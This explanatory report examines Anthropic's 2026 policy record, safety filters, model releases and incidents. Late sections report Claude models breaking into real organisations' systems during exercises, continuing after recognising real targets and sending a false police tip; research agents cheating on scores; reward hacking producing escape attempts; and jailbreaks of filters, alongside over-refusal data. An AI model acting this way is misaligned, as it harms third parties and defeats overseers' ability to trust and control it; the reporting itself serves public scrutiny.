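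Hashim says Anthropic's draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research. But he thinks the draft's shortcomings outweigh these improvements. The draft also does not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could update the rules. This is an odd choice given that Anthropic says AI is advancing too fast for legislation to keep up.

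Nathan Calvin, the safety advocate whose list Amodei answered and general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it would require the judge to consider how blocking a model could harm its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. A judge could presumably weigh both, since Commerce would have to prove the danger first. But a developer could appeal if the judge ignored its losses, and the public would have no equivalent complaint. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

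Mowshowitz thinks the draft shows that Anthropic fears the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it fears the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. Hashim also sees a company protecting itself after the summer's export controls. That explanation is natural, and Anthropic had a legitimate complaint about orders given over the phone. But the summer probably strengthened a preference Anthropic already had, since in 2024, when nobody had shut down any of its models, it tried to limit enforcement that takes place before a disaster.

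### Cimino's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered on X that weekend. He said congressional offices had wanted to know what Anthropic's June policy framework would look like as a bill. The draft, he said, didn't contain everything the company wanted, and some ideas, including those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were too new to put into legal language.

On preemption, Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. He called the draft's wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down its models. Mowshowitz found this better than a full defence of the text, but still unacceptable, because the draft fell far short of a very strong standard. He also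 thinks circulating a weak bill does damage even if its author wants a stronger one, because negotiations start from it.

Cimino defended the courts' role by comparing it to their role in urgent cases of workplace or chemical danger. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses it. Mowshowitz replied that workplace dangers are ordinary, while a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible. He pointed out that even under workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants officials to be able to take a model down at once and argue about it afterwards. He accepts that they could abuse this power, and says the sudden action against Anthropic's Fable 5 did lasting damage to relations with allies. To address this, he proposes a formal procedure with a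 quick appeal.

Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. A model dangerous enough to need blocking could be stolen or do serious harm during a few days of litigation, while a developer whose model is blocked by mistake loses a few days' revenue. A short emergency order followed by a prompt hearing would protect Anthropic from most abuse without delaying protection for the public.

Cimino also said that the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or its export controls. That is hard to reconcile with the clause that stops every other agency from suspending a model, and Congress would have to say whether the clause overrides those powers.

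The harm threshold was Cimino's easiest point to defend, because Anthropic had copied the figures from California law. But California's SB 53 uses them to define which risks companies' safety frameworks must cover, so a high threshold there lets a company leave smaller dangers out of a document. In Anthropic's draft, the same figures limit when the government may stop a model, and the danger must also be imminent. The government might therefore be unable to stop a model that could help someone make a weapon in a year's time. Bot Mutiny notes that none of the summer's known hacking incidents appears to have caused harm on that scale. Commerce could still argue that the next incident would, but it would have to prove it. Cimino conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

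In December, according to EconoTimes, Amodei said that he had not read the document, that his team had gone beyond what it was supposed to produce, and that the language on preemption was too broad. He said Anthropic's position had not changed and that he would take part in lobbying himself. His account makes deliberate deception less likely, but it also means that a company that wants careful oversight of AI was giving Congress a bill on the subject that its chief executive had not read.

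### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two and a half weeks before the leak, the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The signatories were Amodei of Anthropic, Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. The companies agreed to set up robust internal controls, work with an independent outside auditor and have a committee of each board review the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

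The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to the signatories to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The signatories did not rule out turning the steps into law later, and Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

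The accord changes little for the safety-focused labs, since OpenAI already had a safety committee and Anthropic already let METR examine its unredacted evidence. It may change more for companies such as Meta. The accord could weaken safety law only if Congress treated it as a substitute for legislation. Trump encouraged that view by praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but Amodei proposed binding rules in November, which suggests that he, at least, wanted legislation as well.

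Calvin's list included Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". The comment also matters for lobbying, because anyone who believes it must oppose every rule that might make Anthropic lose its lead, no matter how much safer the rule would make everyone else. That position contradicts the company's own filing, in which it tells investors that it supports rules that could slow it relative to competitors.

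### Which charge fits which case

| Case | Who would pay | Small firms exempt? | Would it bind Anthropic? | What Anthropic asked for | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Largest developers | In effect | Yes | Less | Weakening |
| Federal moratorium | No AI company | Not applicable | No | No moratorium | Neither |
| SB 53 | Largest developers | From the main duties | Slightly | More, according to Amodei | Neither |
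| RAISE Act | Largest developers | In effect | Yes | Less, at first | Weakening, mildly |
| Chip export controls | Nvidia and Chinese developers | Not applicable | Hardly | More | Capture, in part |
| Leaked draft bill | Frontier labs | Yes, if they don't build frontier models | Slightly | Less than the FRONTIER Act | Weakening |
| White House Accord | The six signatories | Yes | Not legally | Binding rules, two months later | Neither, unless it replaces a law |

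Sacks's theory fits only the export controls, and those hurt Nvidia and Chinese developers rather than American start-ups. In the other cases, the rules either spared small firms or would have burdened large firms more.

The charge of weakening safety law fits Anthropic's record better. Anthropic has readily supported disclosure rules but has tried to narrow rules that let officials act before a disaster. A company would do this if it honestly feared clumsy or malicious officials, or if it didn't want anyone to block its products. Either way, the public would have good information about a dangerous model but little power to stop it. Amodei's November outline breaks with that pattern because it would let the government block models, though Anthropic has yet to show Congress the legal text.

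The charge of weakening regulation applies at least as well to OpenAI and Google. Both resisted SB 1047 and asked for federal preemption, and OpenAI sought an easier way to comply with SB 53. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois audits is the clearest exception. Safety advocates were angrier with Anthropic in October because they had counted on it to ask for more than the others did.

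## Whether the safeguards are too strict

Safety advocates want tighter limits on Anthropic, but many people who use its models think the limits are already too tight. They say the models refuse harmless questions and obstruct legitimate research. They also object to a private company withholding its strongest models and deciding who may have them.

OpenAI heard similar complaints in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent text. It released only a small version at first, for fear that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in stages, and OpenAI released the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Some chatbots of the next few years were cautious in a cruder way, refusing to explain how to "kill" a computer process, apparently because the word sounded violent. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues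 put 250 safe questions to several models in a test called XSTest. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright, so excessive refusals aren't limited to safety-focused labs.

Later measurements are more encouraging for ordinary use. In early 2025 Anthropic's researchers described filters that cut the success rate of attempts to get round a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals in everyday traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. But in OR-Bench, presented the same year, Cui and colleagues compared models from several companies and found that those that refused dangerous requests more often generally refused harmless ones more often too.

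### Why accurate filters block harmless requests

A false positive is a harmless request that a safety filter wrongly blocks. Even a very accurate filter produces many of them if it is looking for something rare. Suppose, for illustration, that people send a lab 10 million requests about biology, and 100 of them are malicious:

| Illustrative filter | Malicious requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocks for each malicious request stopped |
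|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1% | 99 | About 100,000 | About 1,010 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 99 | About 10,000 | About 101 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 90 | About 10,000 | About 111 |

Cutting the rate of wrongful blocks to a tenth lets through about 90,000 more harmless requests and no more malicious ones, but it requires a better filter. A lab that only loosens its existing filter will usually move toward the bottom row, where nine more malicious requests get an answer.

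Attackers can also try again. If a filter catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a lab can ban the account, but persistence is still a good reason to block a wider range of requests.

Anthropic's filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these requests as a "safety margin", because a user who finds a small gap in the filter usually reaches only them and not the dangerous material behind them. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026, than in any earlier launch.

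Better filters cannot fully solve the problem, because the same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that reads only a request's text cannot reliably tell whether it came from a pharmacologist or from someone who wants to poison people.

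### Biologists and the Fable 5 filters

When Anthropic introduced its stricter protections in 2025, it said it was trying to stop only "the most pernicious" misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. A year later it was no longer sure that this was enough. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company had become worried about well-resourced attackers, and that its models had become better at real laboratory science. In one test, its strongest models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is needed for gene therapy but might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

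Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. When a filter fired, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus, answered instead. This is milder than a refusal, and Anthropic said it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But a low overall rate can still mean a heavy burden on a few people. If 2% of sessions concerned biology and the filter fired in every one, the overall rate would be only 2%, but biologists couldn't use the new model for biology at all.

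Users quickly complained about Fable 5. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that it treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. The news report *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* also lists bug reports from programmers, including one who had typed only a greeting and another who wanted help with a CV for a job in software security.

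Anthropic wrote that it had known the filters would frustrate legitimate biologists, but that waiting for better ones would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In October, Amodei also listed the biology filters among the choices that were commercially expensive for the company.

In August Anthropic retrained the filter on more detailed rules about what to allow, and reported about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model on biology questions. People could now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or lab results. A reduction that large suggests that most of the original blocks had protected nobody, although only Anthropic has measured it. The filter still blocked professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

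For that work, Anthropic offers access to vetted people. In June it said some biomedical researchers would be able to join within weeks. In August it was still promising to close the gap. By the time it announced the next version in *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. They get Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser limits on biology. At that point only American organisations had access to it.

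Vetting users is a sensible response when a filter can't identify them, and governments already license laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. But a laboratory can usually appeal if a government rejects it, whereas Anthropic can choose its customers as it likes. When Anthropic exempted some users from its filters in 2025, it considered the legitimacy of their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security. Those tests are reasonable, but a university department in a rich country can pass them much more easily than a small start-up or a clinic in Nairobi.

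### The restricted release of Mythos

Selected organisations got Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme that offered up to $100 million in usage credits. They were meant to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Altman called the restriction marketing, so it matters whether the model was unusually good at hacking.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests that mostly measure exploit writing and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The British government's AI Security Institute also found a marked improvement, chiefly in simulated attacks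 with many steps, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The gain in finding flaws is much less certain. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May, but they had also begun to spend far more on looking. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos was better than those tools.

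By May some of the alarm about Mythos looked excessive. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) nevertheless quotes someone saying that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, making it easier for less skilled people to use. That month Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests in which an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, seemed just as powerful as Mythos. Epoch AI thinks some comparisons between Mythos and GPT-5.5 were misleading because they used an early version of Mythos or tests too easy to show a difference between the models. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of trend.

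The restriction therefore gave defenders a head start of months at most, but that can still be useful. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the new models, including Mythos, had done a year's worth of testing for weaknesses in under three weeks. Anthropic also had better grounds for caution than OpenAI had in 2019, since it could measure what its model could do and had a definite use for the time. After two months it released Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class. The restriction has better evidence behind it than Anthropic's other cautious decisions that year, though organisations outside the programme had to defend themselves with weaker tools in the meantime.

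### Fable 5's silent switching

Users saw a notice when Fable 5's filters sent a biology or hacking question to the weaker model, but not for some requests about advanced AI development. Anthropic had disclosed this, but in a 319-page safety document, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

When the switch is hidden, a researcher comparing models may publish the weaker model's results under Fable's name, and a programmer who gets a bad answer can't tell whether to rephrase the question or use another product. The secrecy also undermined Anthropic's argument for safety by example, since other companies can learn little from a safeguard that users aren't supposed to notice.

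Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He wrote that if Anthropic wanted to slow down AI that improves AI, it should stop using its best model for frontier development and let everyone else use it. His proposal would make it harder for the leading lab to get further ahead, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the field, because competitors could use the model to catch up and then overtake that lab. Howard did identify an awkward asymmetry, though, since Anthropic treated this work as too sensitive for some of its customers while doing a great deal of it in-house.

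The day after the launch, Anthropic promised to show users every such switch and to give software developers a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson said. The company kept the restriction, which it defended as a way to stop foreign adversaries from improving their chips and to enforce its ban on using Claude to build competing models. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters, as Fortune (2026) reported.

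The correction was quick and addressed the most serious part of the complaint. OpenAI had a similar dispute with users in September 2025, when they noticed that ChatGPT was moving some emotional conversations to a different model without announcing it. In both cases the company's reason for switching models was defensible, but its reason for not telling people was poor.

### The June directive

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreigners anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models off for everybody. Two days before the order, Amodei had asked in his June essay for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models (Axios,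 *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Anthropic says they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

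Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts made the same argument. More than 40 security specialists signed a letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi model could do the same work, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They added that security people had joked about Fable's strict filters on launch day. Stamos said that a demonstration of a flaw helps both attackers and the people repairing it, and that only the restricted Mythos models could turn one into a fully automated attack.

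Officials thought Anthropic was putting its share sale first. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wrote that some things are "more important than revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). A more careful defence of the order starts from Anthropic's own view that Mythos-level hacking was too dangerous for general release. Only Fable 5's filters kept that capability from the public, and British testers had already made progress toward a universal jailbreak, a technique that switches off a whole class of safeguards. An official who learned of a smaller gap in the filters could not have known on the first day how far it went.

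That argument justifies a few days of caution better than it justifies nearly three weeks without the model, and it doesn't justify the method. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide on the grounds the department gave. The department had also advised companies three times that using software remotely is not an export. One customer with staff in Canada sued. The government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted, so outsiders had trouble judging its reasons.

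On 26 June the department let trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

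Officials had judged the safeguards too weak, and many experts thought their response was excessive. The experts have the better evidence, because a gap that gives users only what a cheaper model already offers adds little danger. Yet the dispute ended with a stricter filter. A lab that has lost its main product over a minor gap has a strong reason to block more than it needs to. Anthropic has since proposed grading such gaps by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easily people can find and use them. An agreed scale would let officials act on how serious a gap is, rather than only on whether one exists.

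### What the caution costs and what it prevents

Anthropic's own claims about its models imply that the safeguards could slow science considerably. It says Mythos 5 helped its protein designers do parts of drug design about ten times faster. If that is right, a biologist who gets the weaker model could take much longer to do the same work, and some patients may eventually wait longer for a treatment.

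On the other side, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. One scientist, in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, had spent weeks trying to adapt H5N1 bird flu to spread between people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked Gregory Koblentz, a specialist in biological weapons, about the cases. He said it was impossible to tell whether any of them was connected to a weapons programme, because researchers also study all these pathogens for public health. Some of the scientists had disguised their location, which might mean that they were being secretive or only that they wanted the best tool.

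In another of the five cases, Claude refused to help a group write a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The group then took the request to another company's model, which had weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not say whether that model answered. If it did, the refusal achieved very little. The benefit of a strict filter therefore depends on what rival companies' models allow.

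A rough calculation shows how much turns on unknown numbers. Take the first filter in the table, which blocks about 1,010 harmless requests for each malicious one it stops. Suppose a biological attack would do $100 billion of damage. The question is how likely a malicious request must be to cause an attack, if the filter lets it through, before the filter is worth having:

| Illustrative cost of each wrongful block | Filter that wrongly blocks 1% | Filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% |
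|---|---|---|
| $5, for a few wasted minutes | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 200 million |
| $500, for a delayed experiment | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2 million |

On these figures, even a clumsy filter is easy to justify for people with ordinary health questions, but the decision is much closer for professional researchers. This supports Anthropic's plan to give researchers separate access and makes the plan's slow start more serious. A better filter makes the decision easier in every case. The relevant probability is only how much this model's answer raises the chance of an attack, compared with what the attacker could get elsewhere.

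For users, the alternative to a filtered model is sometimes no new model at all. In June, Anthropic's realistic alternative was to release nothing for weeks or months, and a biologist who gets the older model's answers is no worse off than before the launch. In November, Anthropic chose to wait until its filters were good enough for its next models. Amodei counted this among the "costly delays" the company had accepted (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). People who disliked the broad filters may like the delay even less, since it also keeps the new models from programmers and lawyers.

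Much of the evidence needed to settle the matter is missing. Anthropic's figures count sessions, switches and interventions, but not the share of a working biologist's legitimate requests that the filters block. A fair comparison would put the same professional questions to every lab's current models and also test how well each model resists misuse. Outsiders don't know how many blocked requests came from people who meant harm, or what those people did next, which makes the safeguards' benefit hard to judge. Independent reviewers could examine a sample of blocked requests under confidentiality. Anthropic could also learn something about how much the safeguards hinder research by using its own access programme to compare what vetted scientists achieve with Mythos 5.1 and what similar scientists achieve with the weaker model.

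## Whether the safety work protects people

Filters against biological weapons do not protect people from fraud that a chatbot helped to write. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says Anthropic has fallen short on such ordinary harms since its first safety policy. In her view, the company focuses on possible future catastrophes and neglects the problems with current models, including chatbots' routine errors. She says it is now dropping the "veneer of safety" it used in its marketing because the veneer no longer serves its interests.

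The design of safety frameworks partly supports her view. Anthropic's capability thresholds concern dangers such as biological weapons and automated AI research, so a model could help with thousands of frauds without approaching any threshold. Criminals have already used Claude in fraud schemes and tried to create malware with it, and cybersecurity researchers say that someone used it to steal Mexican government data.

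The labs reply that they deal with misuse such as fraud under other policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid it in their terms of use, close offenders' accounts and publish reports on the abuse they find. They still reserve their most elaborate tests and outside reviews for harm that hasn't happened yet.

Authors complain that the labs copied their work to build their models, and testing a finished model for dangerous abilities does nothing for them. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train Claude on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of millions of pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Authors have sued OpenAI and Google too. The labs say that training on published work is fair use, and the ruling partly supports them.

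### Military use

Anthropic prohibits fraud but permits most military work. An opinion article in The American Conservative, *The Big Problem with Anthropic's 'AI Safety' Brand*, describes Claude as part of Maven, a targeting system from the defence company Palantir. American planners reportedly used it to analyse intelligence and produce prioritised lists of targets in Iran. The article says Claude was probably involved in the bombing of an elementary school that killed more than 160 people, mostly young girls. It also cites reports that Claude played a role in the operation to seize Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, in which more than 80 people died. Public reports do not establish what Claude contributed to either operation.

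Anthropic refuses to let the military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it lost a Pentagon contract over that refusal. Jack Poulson, who left Google in protest at its work on a censored search engine for China, suspects the dispute was partly marketing.

Amodei has answered questions about one strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. He maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision.

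Amodei may be right about the red lines, but they leave out much of what worries his critics. If a model proposes the wrong building as a target and a hurried officer approves it, the people inside die even though a human made the final decision. Amodei's ignorance of what the customer did is also a problem, because a company that relies on safeguards needs that information to tell whether they worked. Suppliers of military software rarely have it, which is a reason to settle the conditions before the sale. The Index's reviewers recommended stronger safeguards for military use and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually abandoned earlier bans on military work.

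### Whether future risks crowd out present ones

Many critics who focus on AI's present harms also say that talk of extinction distracts people from them. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants saw different portrayals of AI's risks, and those who saw apocalyptic warnings remained just as concerned about current problems. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present ones.

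This is good evidence against the idea that the public can only worry about one thing at a time. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited money. AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on immediate harms but takes long-term risks seriously, objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence gets in debates about regulation. A writer in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that a focus on extinction becomes counterproductive once it crowds out other kinds of safety research. An experiment on readers' opinions can't measure how often such crowding out happens.

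The Index is a rough check on the labs, and its grades do not suggest that they have solved the problem of catastrophic risk while neglecting present harm. If fear of catastrophe had drawn effort away from present harm, the labs should score higher on catastrophe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all scored higher on current harms. Anthropic received a B- for current harms and a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping much more powerful AI under control. One reason for the gap may be that controlling a future superintelligence is harder than protecting users' privacy. The category for current harms also leaves out some of what the critics care about, such as payment for authors.

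### When a better safety score only means a stronger model

Labs usually report progress on safety as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A higher score can be misleading because a more capable model does better on most tests, including many labeled as safety tests. Presenting such a gain in capability as progress on safety is called safetywashing.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined how closely the safety scores of several dozen models followed their general capability. They summarized each model's capability in a single score, based on its results in ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Many safety scores followed capability very closely, including those on TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. But on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

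Suppose a model's safety score is normally 40 plus half its capability score. A lab's old model has a capability score of 60 and its new one has 80, so the safety score rises from 70 to 80. The lab can truthfully announce a gain of ten points, but any developer would have got the same gain by building the stronger model. If the new model had scored 84 on safety, only the last four points would need another explanation, such as better safety training.

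Users still benefit when a model makes fewer mistakes, whatever the cause. But a lab could spend its whole safety budget on goals that ordinary product development would have reached anyway. And if dangers such as deception don't shrink as models improve, rising scores on the other tests would hide that.

Researchers have since designed tests that try to separate the two. In 2025 Ren and colleagues published MASK, which finds out what a model believes and then checks whether its answers change under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. A lab can also avoid the problem by keeping the model the same and changing only the training method.

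### What automated researchers have fixed

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used that design in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, setting AI agents to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small, freely available models. These included deception, invented facts, social bias, privacy violations and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Several of these are also harms that critics such as Khlaaf want the labs to take seriously, so alignment research overlaps with research on present harm more than the dispute suggests.

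For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the small model, received a score and tried again. The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, so raising a model from 60% to 70% on a test closed a quarter of the gap. Chen and colleagues multiplied the scores from three to five such tests, so a method had to improve every test to score above zero. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

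The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, including on a test the agents never saw, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each model had only half an hour of extra training, so the gains are unlikely to be safetywashing.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven problems the researchers tackled. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

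The improvements were also far from complete. In two runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. An early trial on a much stronger model was more encouraging. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 to a score of 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model after all of Anthropic's alignment training.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues detected and excluded these cases, but they note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

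All of this depends on having a test that reveals the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results people find hard to judge, so automated researchers could produce convincing work that contains a critical mistake. Developers would know they had a reason to stop if the research failed, but if they didn't detect the mistake, they would go ahead believing they had succeeded.

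### The incidents of 2026

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. In July it discovered three cases its tests had missed, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each case, the model was doing a security exercise with a fictional target and had been told it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the exercise.

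Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because the models had been led to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. A letter to Congress described them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", in a passage that Calvin quoted and Mowshowitz reproduced. But the July account had already reported evidence against this reading, since one model carried on after recognising in its written reasoning that its target was real.

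By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers edited the record of the worst incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, then reran the model from that point. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model shown the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It admitted that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

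Anthropic found no sign that the models in these incidents had pursued goals of their own, worked with other agents or hidden what they did. One model stopped unprompted after identifying its target as real, but it usually kept going when Anthropic reran that case.

Anthropic's first explanation, misconfiguration, was hasty, and the company corrected it with evidence that few outsiders could have produced. But it was also the more reassuring explanation, and Anthropic gave it to Congress in a letter it later had to correct. A company that wants legislators to rely on its reports of danger shouldn't give them the reassuring explanation first.

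Casar (2026), a Texas congressman who had asked Anthropic about the incidents, called its reply of 24 August insufficient. He pointed out that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic had not started looking until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. He compared Anthropic's response unfavourably with that of OpenAI, which had published a full technical report, quarantined the model at the centre of its incident and held back its largest planned training run. However, some OpenAI staff had noticed unauthorised communication by its models in late May, and nobody had escalated it.

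Outside scrutiny helped complete Anthropic's account. While collecting records for METR, the company found a batch that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

### What Anthropic learned from them

Anthropic suspects that part of the cause is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. If a task is broken or has a loophole, the model can learn to cheat to get the reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company froze changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of them. To see what such flaws can do, its researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, that model tried to break out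 of its test environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor the company's released models misbehaved as much.

This result is useful because it connects a specific flaw in training to dangerous behaviour, which gives developers something to fix. But Anthropic also found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms, and it does not think cheating in training is the only cause of the behaviour.

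Anthropic's newer models do better in a simulation based on the worst incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still high, even in a test designed to tempt the models. Anthropic is cautious about the figures because the newer models misbehaved only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

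In October Anthropic disclosed another set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. One model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than those from the summer and considers their impact minimal. In response, it restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

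A false tip to the police is a small example of the harm both groups of critics fear. Khlaaf would see it as an ordinary chatbot error, while someone worried about extinction would see it as a model acting in the world without permission.

### Monitors as a second line of defence

If training can't guarantee good behaviour, a lab can still watch its models and step in. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had disclosed in July:

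| Monitor | Result for the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block an action before it happens | Reliably catch this kind of behaviour |
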